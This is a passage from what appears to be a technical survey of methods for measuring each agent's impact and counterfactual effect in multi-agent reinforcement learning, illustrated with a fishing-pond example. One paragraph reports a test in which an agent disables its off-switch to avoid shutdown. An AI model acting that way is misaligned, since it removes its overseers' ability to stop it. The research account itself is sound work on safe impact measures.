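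To estimate the scope, Han and colleagues let one agent act at random while every other agent repeats a single action, chosen at random at the start of each episode. They sort the changes in each number in the state into bins of equal width and calculate the mutual information for one number at a time, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the state. The method doesn't require returning the environment to an earlier state. They used 10,000 recorded steps for their largest battle and 2,000 for each of the other tasks. They set the threshold at 0.3, and any value from 0.15 to 0.45 gave the correct scope for almost all actions.

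Their training method, ISA, gives each agent a goal that covers only the numbers in its scope. In one battle of three units, for example, an agent's scope was its own position and the enemies' health. When several agents can influence a number, such as enemy health, ISA rewards an agent for progress on it only if the agent's current action can affect it. An agent that walks while a teammate presses a button gets no credit for the button. In battles where the team received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, ISA did up to 56% better than the strongest competing method, and it solved several tasks that the others failed. When the researchers tested a version without influence scopes on one task, it didn't learn the task.

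An agent with an empty scope has no detectable effect on the environment. Han and colleagues suggest using empty scopes to identify such "dummy" agents, though their method assumes that a team has none. Whether an effect is detectable depends on the threshold δ, since a high enough δ empties every scope.

Joint effects can also go undetected. For example, two robots with six actions each might be able to lift an apple only together. One robot's choice then matters only when the other is set to "collect", which is one time in six. Even if both always start beside the apple, the mutual information averages about 0.11 bits, well below 0.3, so the apple is in neither robot's scope. If one robot could lift the apple alone, it would be 0.65 bits.

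The scope also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If the third fisher tossed a coin to decide between catching 10 and 11 fish, the catch would still carry one bit of information about the stock, as long as the bins were narrow enough to separate a fall of 12.5 from one of 13.75. The designer still needs a distance to measure how much an agent changed the state.

### Squared distance between features

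EMuReL uses half the squared Euclidean distance, which means it squares the difference in each feature, adds up the squares and halves the total. For the pond, an impact of 12.5 becomes 78.1 and an impact of 37.5 becomes 703.1, so the third fisher has nine times the first fisher's impact instead of three times. Like the absolute difference, the squared distance doesn't show the direction of the change.

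When the state has several features, the measured change depends on their units. Switching water temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, multiplies its contribution by 3.24, even though nothing in the pond has changed. Yu and colleagues avoid this by normalising the features before comparing them. Some features, such as whether a door is open, have no natural scale, so Han and colleagues add a Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ. A more basic limitation is that a distance between features measures how different two states look, but not what anyone can still do in them.

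### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by what the agent can no longer reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum is over all policies. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. A simple deviation measure is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting from the actual state s back to the comparison state s′. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, however small, which is why one broken vase counts as much as a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state x in the set of states S:

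d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

In a small grid world used to test both measures, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Neither push can be exactly undone, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simple measure therefore gave both pushes the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter route. Relative reachability penalised the corner push more, because it rules out every state with the box somewhere else, so the agent took the longer route.

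Suppose the pond has one target state, a full stock of 100, and γ is 0.9 per season. If all fishing stops, the actual stock of 62.5 needs three seasons to recover, so R is 0.9³, or 0.729. Without the first fisher, the stock would be 75 and would need two seasons, so R would be 0.81. Without the third, the pond would already be full, and R would be 1. The loss is therefore 0.081 for the first fisher and 0.271 for the third. With γ = 1, both losses are zero because the pond can recover, and only emptying it would cause a loss.

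Relative reachability counts only losses. A fisher who restocked an empty pond would have no impact, because the restocked pond can be emptied again. The measure also gives every state the same weight, although people care far more about some than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback. They consider the exact calculation intractable for anything more complex than small grids, because it covers all pairs of states.

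### Attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the measure adds up how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn each of them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most future reward the agent could expect under the i-th function after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The functions needn't include the goal the designer cares about. In grid worlds, even five randomly generated functions were enough to make an agent avoid side effects, which suggests that the abilities to pursue different goals tend to increase and decrease together.

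When an action raises the value of some goals and lowers the value of others, taking absolute changes stops the gains and losses from cancelling. Suppose one goal at the pond is to catch fish, and its attainable value equals the stock. Another is to grow water plants that fish eat, and its attainable value is 100 minus the stock. The third fisher's catch lowers the first value by 37.5 and raises the second by 37.5. The signed changes sum to zero, but the absolute changes sum to 75.

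Turner and colleagues had another reason to count gains. In one test, an agent would be shut down unless it disabled an off-switch. Disabling the switch makes almost every goal easier to achieve than it would be after a shutdown, so a measure that counts only losses does not penalise it. The agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while the agent penalised for absolute changes left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern when the baseline was inaction from the start, but they warn that penalising gains can discourage desirable changes. Whether a measure that ignores the direction of change can show cooperation is a separate problem.

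Naiff and Goel point out that reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent itself can do, so in a shared environment they can miss its effect on others. A fisher who padlocks the only gate to the pond and keeps the key can still reach every state and pursue every goal, but the other two can no longer fish. To measure that impact, the designer would have to calculate the other fishers' abilities. Naiff and Goel also object that attainable utility seems to conflate impact with utility. Restraining a person who might commit a crime, for example, has a large impact, but its value is debatable and perhaps only slightly positive.

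*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises the measure by allowing any scoring function in place of the Q-values. It also adjusts the penalty's weight while the system runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### Rescaling to a fixed range

These measures produce numbers on very different scales, so designers usually rescale them before using them in a reward. EMuReL brings impacts into the range from 0 to 1 by unity-based normalisation, which subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range:

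scaled impact = (impact − smallest) / (largest − smallest)

If the smallest and largest values come from the three fishers in a single season, the impacts of 12.5, 12.5 and 37.5 become 0, 0 and 1. The first two fishers lowered the next stock by 12.5 fish each, but after rescaling they seem to have had no effect. If the third fisher had taken 11 fish instead of 30, the impacts would have been 12.5, 12.5 and 13.75, and the result would again be 0, 0 and 1. If all three had taken 10, the formula would divide zero by zero. EMuReL multiplies an agent's reward by its scaled impact when other agents compare that reward with their own, so a fisher with a scaled impact of 0 would count as having earned nothing.

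Several other methods keep the smaller effects:

| Method | First fisher | Second fisher | Third fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity-based, across the three fishers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Divide by the largest impact | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Divide by the sum of impacts | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Divide by the stock without that fisher | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The last row resembles the method of Turner and colleagues, who divide the penalty by the total value the agent could attain by doing nothing. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 100 then leaves the scaled penalty unchanged. An action that makes every goal unattainable scores exactly 1, which gives a reference point for other scores.

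The smallest and largest values can also come from a long record of seasons. If a fisher caught nothing in one of those seasons and no impact ever exceeded 37.5, unity-based normalisation gives 0.33, 0.33 and 1. But a single extreme season would shrink all the other scores. Yu and colleagues normalise with running statistics and clip the result. This limits the influence of extremes and preserves the order of the scores, except that all effects beyond the limit become equal.

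## Estimating a state that never occurred

Nobody observes the comparison state, but a designer who can reset the environment can produce it directly by re-running a step without one agent. This takes a separate re-run for each agent. EMuReL's training runs in Cleanup had five agents and lasted more than 200 million steps, so re-running every step for each agent would have added over a billion steps. EMuReL instead trains each agent to predict the next state, and obtains the comparison state by leaving one agent out of the prediction.

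### EMuReL's estimator, step by step

In EMuReL's experiments, an agent sees only a 15 × 15 window of the grid. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi therefore measure the impact of agent j on what agent k sees. Five agents produce 20 such impacts at every step, and each agent calculates four of them with its own set of networks.

The first network is the encoder φ. It turns the window sₖ that agent k saw before the step, and the window sₖ′ that it saw afterwards, into two short lists of features. The second is the forward model f, which predicts the later features from the earlier ones:

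φ̂(a) = f( φ(sₖ), uₖ, a )

Here a is the joint action and uₖ is a memory that stands in for the parts of the grid agent k can't see. Training adjusts the forward model and the encoder to reduce the forward loss, which is half the squared distance between the predicted and the real features:

L_F = ½ ‖ φ̂(a) − φ(sₖ′) ‖²

This loss alone would allow a useless solution. If the encoder gave every window the same features, the forward model could predict them perfectly. The inverse model, which has to recover the agents' actions from the features, prevents this. It also receives uₖ, and it gives a probability for every action each agent could have taken. Its loss is

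L_I = −Σⱼ log P(aⱼ)

where P(aⱼ) is the probability it gave to the action that agent j really took. A probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. The encoder's training also has to reduce this loss, so giving every window the same features no longer works.

The memory uₖ comes from another network, the model of other agents, which Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues introduced in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* (2018). This network predicts the other agents' next actions from agent k's view and everyone's previous actions. To predict them well, it has to track where the others are and what they can probably see. The forward model needs the same information, because an agent just outside the window may walk into it on the next step. When Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi replaced this memory with the one from the agent's own policy network, the agents earned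 less reward in Cleanup. This comparison, which used only the best four runs of each version, suggests that the memory helps training but doesn't show how much of the hidden state it contains.

To remove agent j, EMuReL sets to zero all the weights that connect j's action to the forward model, and runs the model again. The impact is half the squared distance between the two predictions:

dₖⱼ = ½ ‖ φ̂(a) − φ̂₋ⱼ(a₋ⱼ) ‖²

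The subscript −j means "without agent j". EMuReL then rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

Per-agent impact compares the real next state with the comparison state, but this formula replaces the real state with a second prediction. Any error the two predictions share cancels out. If a forward model for the pond always predicted five fish too many, it would give 67.5 with the first fisher and 80 without, and the difference would still be the correct 12.5. Errors that arise only when the model runs without agent j don't cancel.

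### From curiosity to impact

The encoder, forward model and inverse model come from the curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues, who designed it for a single agent. They trained the networks on a weighted sum of the two losses, (1 − β) · L_I + β · L_F, and gave the agent a reward proportional to the forward loss. The reward was larger where the agent couldn't yet predict the consequences of its actions, which encouraged it to explore.

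In *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) combined curiosity with empowerment, a reward for having influence, in a "social curiosity module" for several agents. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that such rewards changed the results in Cleanup and Harvest under PPO, a widely used training algorithm, but did not tune PPO's settings. EMuReL's forward and inverse models follow the structure of this module.

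A curiosity reward measures the forward model's prediction error, so it shrinks as the model improves. EMuReL instead uses the model to estimate how much the prediction depends on one agent's input, so its impact estimates are only as accurate as the model.

### Predicting for a missing agent

The forward model must therefore be accurate when an agent is missing, but EMuReL's published training procedure doesn't train it for that case. Both losses use the full joint action, and EMuReL switches off an agent's input only when it calculates impacts. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi say that dropout inspired this removal step, but dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so that the rest learns to work without them.

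The games don't provide examples of missing agents either. Both environments come from *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (2019), a code base by Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues in which the user sets the number of agents before training starts. Perolat and colleagues' version of the commons game would have provided some examples, because its beam took agents out of play for 25 steps. In EMuReL's version, a hit instead reduces the target's reward by 50.

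The output with an agent's weights set to zero is therefore an extrapolation, and a model that predicts every real step perfectly can still get it wrong. Suppose the first two fishers always take 10 fish each from a pond of 100, and the third takes either 10 or 30. The next stock is 87.5 or 62.5. A simple forward model starts from a constant and adds one weight if the third fisher took 10 and another if the third fisher took 30. Removing the fisher sets both weights to zero, which leaves the constant. All three models in the table fit the data exactly:

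| Constant (predicted stock without the third fisher) | Weight for taking 10 | Weight for taking 30 | Impact of taking 10 | Impact of taking 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −12.5 | −37.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 75 | 12.5 | −12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

Only the first model gives the correct impacts. If training starts with all three numbers at zero and reduces the squared error in small steps, it arrives at the third model, in which a catch of 10 seems to have three times the impact of a catch of 30. EMuReL's network is larger and nonlinear, so its errors may be quite different, but its losses don't favour the correct impacts either.

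Zeroing the weights also removes only part of the agent. If agent j was inside agent k's window before the step, the encoded window still shows it there, and the memory still holds information about it. The forward model therefore receives a description of an agent that is present but takes none of its possible actions, not even "no operation", so the input matches neither a removed agent nor an idle one.

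To learn what happens without an agent, the forward model needs training steps in which that agent is absent. Hiding agents' actions at random during training would get the model used to missing inputs, but an agent whose action was hidden still acted, so the model would learn to predict the average result of what that agent usually does. For a third fisher who takes 10 and 30 equally often, it would predict a stock of 75, which is the "own average" baseline rather than the stock without that fisher.

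Cleanup and Harvest are simulators, so a designer could generate such steps. A modest sample of re-runs would show how close EMuReL's estimates come to the true impacts, but Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi don't report this comparison. They judge the method by how much reward its agents collect, and agents can learn well from a signal that doesn't measure impact accurately.

### Holding chance fixed

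As the pond's good and bad seasons showed, a re-run with different luck gives the wrong value for an agent's impact. Averaging over re-runs corrects this for some measures of difference but not others. Suppose the stock grows by either 0% or 50% each season, with equal probability. The three fishers leave 50 fish, and 60 would remain without the first fisher.

| Actual growth | Growth in the comparison | Actual stock | Stock without the first fisher | Difference |
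|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 75 | 90 | 15 |
| 0% | 50% | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| 50% | 0% | 75 | 60 | −15 |

The first two rows show the fisher's impact in a bad season and a good one. The last two mix the fisher's effect with a change in the weather. In the last row, the fisher seems to have added 15 fish to the pond by catching 10.

Averaging over many re-runs corrects a signed difference, since the four differences average 12.5, the same as the first two alone. It doesn't correct a distance, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out. With separate draws, the average absolute difference is 20 instead of 12.5. Separate draws would also make a fisher who caught nothing appear to have an impact. The stock would be 60 or 90 in both worlds, and the two would differ by 30 in half of all cases, for an average distance of 15, which is more than the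 true average of 12.5 for catching 10 fish.

EMuReL's forward model doesn't sample the weather, so it avoids this error. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average outcome. If it also handled a missing agent correctly, it would predict 62.5 with the first fisher and 75 without, a difference of 12.5 in every season. That is right on average, but the fisher left the pond with 10 fewer fish in a bad season and 15 fewer in a good one.

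Designers usually repeat a run's random draws by reusing the seed, the number from which the simulator generates them. This can fail if the agent's absence changes how many draws the simulator makes. Suppose a version of Harvest makes one draw for every empty cell where an apple could regrow. If an agent ate an apple, there is one more empty cell, and every cell after it in the sequence receives a different draw than it would have without the agent. Apples then regrow in different cells across the field in the two runs, and the agent seems to be the cause. Giving each cell its own sequence of draws prevents this.

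### Inferring luck from what happened

Without a simulator, there is no seed to reuse, and the analyst has to work out from the record what the luck was. Structural causal models, a framework developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, make this possible. In such a model, every observed variable is a function of other observed variables, its "parents", and of a noise term that nobody observes:

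V = f(parents of V, U)

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) represents a multi-agent decision process so that all randomness is in noise terms. The next state depends on the current state, the joint action and noise, and each agent's action depends on the state and its own noise. Once the noise terms are fixed, the model determines everything else.

Estimating a counterfactual takes three steps. The analyst infers the noise from what happened, replaces the agent's action, and runs the model again with the same noise. In the pond, the noise is the season's growth. If 50 fish remained after fishing and the next stock was 75, growth was 50%. If the first fisher had caught nothing, 60 fish would have remained, and the same growth would have produced a stock of 90, so the fisher's impact is 15 fish. When several values of the noise are consistent with what happened,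 the analyst samples from them and averages the results.

The second and third steps are simple if the function f is known. Data alone don't determine f, however, even in unlimited amounts. Suppose half of all years are warm and half are cool, and nobody records the temperature. Two models could both explain the pond:

| Model | Growth with 50 fish left, warm year | Growth with 50 fish left, cool year | Growth with 60 fish left, warm year | Growth with 60 fish left, cool year |
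|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth always helps | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Warmth harms a fuller pond | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In the second model, warm water might run short of oxygen when more fish share it. Both models predict that the stock will grow in half of all seasons, whether 50 or 60 fish remain, so the same records fit both. Suppose the three fishers leave 50 fish and the next stock is 75. Both models imply that the year was warm. Under the first model, the stock would have been 90 without the first fisher, an impact of 15. Under the second, it would have been 60, so the fisher left the pond with 15 more fish.

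An experiment wouldn't settle the matter. If the fishers tossed a coin each season to decide whether the first one stays at home, they would still see growth half the time in both conditions. Each season happens only once, so they could never see the same season with and without that fisher. A quantity that the causal graph and the data don't determine is called non-identifiable, and Triantafyllou and colleagues note that experimental data wouldn't remove this problem for the counterfactual effects they study. The data do determine the average impact, which is 12.5 in both models.

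### Noise monotonicity

To get a single answer, the analyst has to assume something about how luck works. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity, which requires that the possible values of each variable can be ranked and that a higher noise value never leads to a lower-ranked one, whatever the state and actions were. For the pond, this means that a season that is good for the fish with three fishers can't be a bad one with two. The assumption rules out the model in which warmth harms a fuller pond.

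If the noise terms are also independent of one another, the data then determine the counterfactual. The analyst can treat the noise U as a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and read the outcome off the observed probabilities:

outcome = the smallest value v for which P(outcome ≤ v | parents) ≥ U

An outcome in the bottom tenth of what usually happens thus corresponds to one in the bottom tenth of what would have happened otherwise.

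An observed outcome can be consistent with more than one counterfactual outcome. Suppose the stock grows by 50% with probability 0.5 when 50 fish remain and 0.75 when 60 remain, and otherwise doesn't grow. If 50 fish actually remained and the stock didn't grow, U was at most 0.5. With 60 fish left, the stock fails to grow only when U is at most 0.25. So without the first fisher, the stock would have been 60 or 90 with equal probability. The fisher's impact was therefore 10 or 40, and the best estimate is the average, 25.

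The data can't confirm the assumption, because a noise-monotonic model can reproduce the behaviour of any multi-agent decision process of the kind Triantafyllou and colleagues study, whatever ranking the analyst picks, as they prove. The ranking therefore has to come from knowledge of the environment. The states of a pond can obviously be ranked by the number of fish, but it's much less clear how to rank the possible images of a grid, or an agent's choice between left and right.

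A wrong ranking can make the estimate inaccurate. In one test, six agents move through a network of nodes by going up, down or straight on, and try to end up evenly spread. The researchers knew the true causal model, so they could check estimates of how 854 alternative actions would have changed the result through the other agents' responses. Small mistakes about the agents' policies had little effect on accuracy, but some wrong rankings of the three moves led to large errors. Reversing the correct ranking caused relatively little error, which makes sense because a full reversal still matches outcomes from the same end of the scale.

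### MACIE, a causal model learned from records

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) learns a causal model from records of agents' behaviour and uses it to score each agent's effect on a group outcome, such as total reward. An algorithm first estimates which variables affect which. Random forests, which average the predictions of many small decision trees, then learn how each variable depends on those that affect it. To score an agent, MACIE replaces all its actions in an episode with random ones and uses the model to predict how the other agents and the environment would respond. It does this five times. The agent's basic score is the actual outcome minus the average of the five predicted outcomes.

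A random action could appear in the model's records, unlike the absence of an action. But the agents in the experiments usually chose good moves, so a whole episode of random moves would still have been unusual.

Weinberg tested MACIE on 90 short episodes in four simulated environments. In GridWorld, two agents try to reach their goals at the same time. In CoopNav, three agents spread out over landmarks without colliding. PredatorPrey has two hunters, and Traffic has three sets of traffic lights. The scores below are Shapley values, not the basic scores:

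| Environment | Mean outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | 7.69 | 4.87 | 5.33 | – |
| CoopNav | −73.44 | −6.60 | −9.41 | −10.46 |
| PredatorPrey | 0.00 | −8.33 | 3.33 | – |
| Traffic | −4.53 | −1.08 | −0.54 | −0.71 |

Seven of the ten agents have negative scores, which would mean that replacing their actions with random ones would have improved the outcome. But the paper is inconsistent about the signs. Its discussion gives the Traffic agents positive scores, and elsewhere it describes the CoopNav figures as improvements over random behaviour. The signs are therefore uncertain for six agents.

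The synergy index, which is meant to show whether a team achieves more than its members do separately, has a similar problem. It is the team's outcome minus the sum of the outcomes with only one agent active, divided by the larger of those two numbers. Weinberg interprets CoopNav's index of 0.461 to mean that the team did 46% better than the sum. But CoopNav's outcomes are negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the sign, so by the published formula a positive index means the team did worse than the sum.

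The clearest evidence that the scores follow real differences comes from GridWorld, where the more skilled agent scored 9.6% higher. Scores varied by less than 0.05 between repeated runs, but this doesn't show that the causal model is right, since a wrong model can give the same wrong answer every time. The whole evaluation took 3.18 seconds on an ordinary processor. The random forests had an average R² of 0.71, against 0.54 for linear regression and 0.76 for a neural network that took about 15 times as long to train. R² measures how well a model predicts what the agents did, and the pond examples show that such a model can still be wrong about what would have happened otherwise.

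MACIE's algorithm also has no step that infers the noise. It subtracts an average over alternatives from an outcome that includes the luck of one episode. In the pond with 0% or 50% growth, the average stock without the first fisher is 75. Subtracting it from the actual stock gives −25 after a bad season and 0 after a good one, although the fisher's real effects were −10 and −15. Averaging over many seasons gives the correct score of −12.5, but the score for any single season mostly depends on whether the season was good or bad. Weinberg reports that the alternative outcomes varied widely in the more random environments, with a standard deviation of over 60% of the mean in PredatorPrey. He suggests using more samples or techniques that reduce the variance. More samples would make the average more precise, but they wouldn't remove the luck of the actual episode from the score.

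## Effects that spread over time and through other agents

Most of the figures so far compare two states one step after an action, when much of the damage may still be to come. Suppose the third fisher takes 30 fish in the first season and then gives up fishing. Without that one catch, the pond would hold 100 fish at the end of every season. With it, the stock depends on what the first two fishers do after the first season:

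| End of season | Stock if the other two keep taking 10 each | Stock if they stop fishing too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 53.1 | 78.1 |
| 3 | 41.4 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 26.8 | 100 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 100 |

A one-season measure gives an impact of 37.5 whether the others keep fishing or stop. If they keep fishing, a catch of 20 is more than the reduced stock can replace, and the pond is empty by the sixth season. If they stop, the effect is gone by the fourth.

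### Comparing futures

Krakovna and colleagues noticed that comparing each action with doing nothing at that step misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact in the next state, so the penalty doesn't count any breakage. Two steps later, the vase falls off and breaks. By then it was already on the belt, so it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, and the agent isn't penalized for it.

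Their solution is to run both the actual state and the comparison state forward, with the agent doing nothing from then on, and to compare the two futures. They call these inaction rollouts. Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted average over all later steps:

rollout value = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ V(sₖ)

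Here sₖ is the state after k further steps, V is the value given to a state, and γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. If V is the number of fish and γ is 0.9, the third fisher's catch lowers the rollout value by 83.1 when the others keep fishing and by 5.9 when they stop. The result depends far more on how the others are expected to behave than on the catch. Lindner and colleagues argue that designers still need better rollout policies to account for delayed effects.

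### How others react

In both columns of the table, the other two fishers follow a fixed plan, but agents usually react to one another. Suppose the third fisher goes first each season and the others see what is left. After the third fisher catches 30, they take 10 each, but they would take 15 each if the third fisher were absent. If we hold their catches at 10, removing the third fisher raises the next stock from 62.5 to 100. If we let them respond, the stock rises only to 87.5, so this rebound cancels a third of the gain.

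The total counterfactual effect of an action is how much the outcome would have changed if that action had been different, including changes caused by other agents' later responses. In the pond example, removing the third fisher has a total effect of +25. Weinberg's MACIE and Chen and colleagues' message re-runs both estimate this kind of effect.

The choice between 25 and 37.5 depends on what the figure is for. A council considering a ban on the third fisher should use 25, because that is what the ban would gain. But 25 understates what the third fisher took out of the pond, since it subtracts fish that the other two would have caught.

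When other agents are allowed to respond, their luck can also affect an agent's score. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows this with a simulated chain of four steps. The second step picks 0 or 1 at random, the fourth copies it with probability 0.9, and the outcome is the average of those two numbers. The first and third steps also pick numbers, but nothing uses them. In one run, the second and fourth steps both pick 1, so the outcome is 1.

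If an analyst redraws the useless first step and re-runs the rest with fresh randomness, the re-run also redraws the second step, and the average outcome is 0.5. Redrawing only the second step also gives an average of 0.5. Both steps therefore score −0.5, although the first has no effect. If the analyst instead reuses the original random draws for everything else, as in the pond with random growth, the first step scores 0 and the second scores −0.5.

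In longer chains, the total effect of an early action can become too small to measure. Chen and colleagues took four alternative messages from the first agent in a team, re-ran the team four times with each, and checked whether two halves of the re-runs ranked the messages in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The correlation fell mainly because the first message made much less difference to the result in longer chains, although noise also about doubled between the shortest chain and the longest.

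### Splitting the total effect

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate what an action does through the agents' later choices from what it does through the environment. They use four quantities:

- **Total counterfactual effect:** change the action and let everything else follow.
- **Total agent-specific effect:** keep the real action, but have all agents act afterwards as they would have if the action had been different.
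- **State-specific effect:** change the action, but keep all later actions as they really were.
- **Reverse state-specific effect:** start from the world in which the action was different and everyone responded. Then put the real action back while leaving the responses in place.

"All agents" includes the one whose action changes, since it may act again later. To write the definitions compactly, let Y(x, y) be the expected outcome when the environment is affected by action x, but all later choices are those that would have followed action y. If a is the real action and a′ the alternative, then:

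total effect = Y(a′, a′) − Y(a, a)

agent-specific effect = Y(a, a′) − Y(a, a)

state-specific effect = Y(a′, a) − Y(a, a)

reverse state-specific effect = Y(a, a′) − Y(a′, a′)

The pond with reacting fishers needs four versions of the season. Here a is the third fisher's catch of 30, and a′ is the fisher's absence:

| Version | Third fisher's catch | Catch of each other fisher | Next stock |
|---|---|---|---|
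| Y(a, a), what happened | 30 | 10 | 62.5 |
| Y(a′, a′), third fisher absent, others respond | 0 | 15 | 87.5 |
| Y(a, a′), third fisher present, others act as if alone | 30 | 15 | 50 |
| Y(a′, a), third fisher absent, others don't respond | 0 | 10 | 100 |

The total effect of removal is 87.5 − 62.5 = 25. The agent-specific effect is 50 − 62.5 = −12.5, the damage from the others' larger catches alone. The state-specific effect is 100 − 62.5 = 37.5, which is the third fisher's impact in the simple pond. The reverse state-specific effect is 50 − 87.5 = −37.5, the loss from resuming the third fisher's catch while the others still take 15 each.

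Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that

total effect = agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

In the pond example, 25 = −12.5 − (−37.5). The identity holds because Y(a, a′) appears in both terms on the right and cancels.

### Why the theorem uses the reverse effect

Adding the agent-specific and the ordinary state-specific effects also gives 25 here, but only because each fish caught lowers the next stock by the same amount. Suppose instead that the first two fishers take only 5 each when the third is present, and still take 15 each when the third is absent. The actual next stock is then 75, and the total effect of removal is 87.5 − 75 = 12.5. If the others kept taking 5 each without the third fisher, the stock would grow to 112.5, but the pond holds only 100, so the state-specific effect is 25 instead of 37.5. The agent-specific effect is 50 − 75 = −25, so the two sum to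 zero. The theorem still gives the correct total, −25 − (−37.5) = 12.5.

Another valid split calculates the state-specific effect first and assigns the remainder to the agents. Mahale does this, following an older tradition in causal analysis. In the capped pond, this gives 25 through the state and −12.5 through the agents, whereas Triantafyllou and colleagues' split gives 37.5 and −25. Both add up to 12.5. The size of each agent's or state's part therefore depends partly on the order of calculation, so anyone who reports a split should state the order used.

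*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by assuming that the team's reward is a sum of separate contributions from each agent. The method trains teams whose members act in a fixed order, and it splits each agent's effect into a direct part and an indirect part that comes through the agents who act later. If the third fisher takes 0 or 30 equally often and the others respond by taking 15 or 10 each, respectively, the average next stock is 75. A catch of 30 leaves the stock 12.5 below that average, the sum of a direct effect of −18.75 and an indirect effect of +6.25 from the others' smaller catches. *COSAC* acknowledges that this separation depends on the additive assumption. Its error bounds also show that noise in the reward can affect the indirect part more as the number of later agents grows, while the bound for the direct part does not depend on that number.

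Percentages are misleading when the two parts have opposite signs. In the pond with a total effect of 25, 150% of the effect goes through the state and −50% through the other fishers. Mahale recommends leaving such shares undefined. Opposing effects are common in systems with a checking stage. For example, a document may support approving an application but also cause a later check to raise a flag.

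The parts can cancel completely. If the other two fishers would take 25 each in the third fisher's absence, the next stock would be 62.5 either way, so the total effect of the third fisher's catch of 30 fish would be zero. In Mahale's chain, this happens in about one run in ten, when the fourth step picks the opposite of the second. The second step's total effect is then zero, although its direct effect has a size of 0.25.

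### A clinician and an AI treating sepsis

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the decomposition in a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. A clinician accepts the recommendation or overrides it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives for 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. The AI learned from a slightly wrong disease model that overrates antibiotics and underrates vasopressors, so the clinician sometimes has good reason to disagree.

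In one failed case, the clinician accepted antibiotics and ventilation at step 10. Had the clinician overridden the AI and given vasopressors instead of ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of about 0.82. If the patient had received the original treatment at step 10, but the clinician and the AI had then acted as they would have after the better one, the estimated probability of success is about 0.374. This is the agent-specific effect, and it makes up 45.6% of the total. The other 0.446, or 54.4%, came from the treatment's effect on the patient's state.

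The AI's later choices accounted for more of the agent-specific part than the clinician's did. The researchers suggest using this split to assign blame. A clinician who has never worked with this version of the AI might be expected to foresee how a treatment would affect the patient, but not how the AI would respond. Leaving out the AI's responses would reduce the clinician's blame to 73.5% of the total.

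They also divided the state part among time steps, according to how much of the uncertainty about the effect arose at each. In this case, knowing what the patient's state would have been at step 13 would have removed almost all the uncertainty. Across 437 other actions, usually only a few states mattered much.

For a broader test, they simulated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. They calculated each action's effect through the clinician alone, through the AI alone and through both together. The separate effects didn't add up to the joint one, with discrepancies of up to 95%, so the researchers used Shapley values to divide the joint effect. The clinician's share shrank as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

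In earlier work on agent-specific effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that an AI's recommendation can matter mainly because of how a clinician reacts to it. They set the clinician's trust at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked at changes to the AI's recommendations that would have raised the probability of success by more than 0.8. For close to 40% of these, the effect through the clinician alone was above 0.75. An alternative treatment can therefore score well because it would have prompted the clinician to step in, even if it was no better for the patient.

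An older measure, the path-specific effect, was less reliable at separating the two. It sometimes gave a positive effect "through the clinician" even when the clinician accepted everything. In the version tested, the alternative treatment still reaches the patient, so its medical benefit counts towards the clinician's effect. The agent-specific effect keeps the original treatment and changes only the clinician's later choices.

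### A planner that only gives instructions

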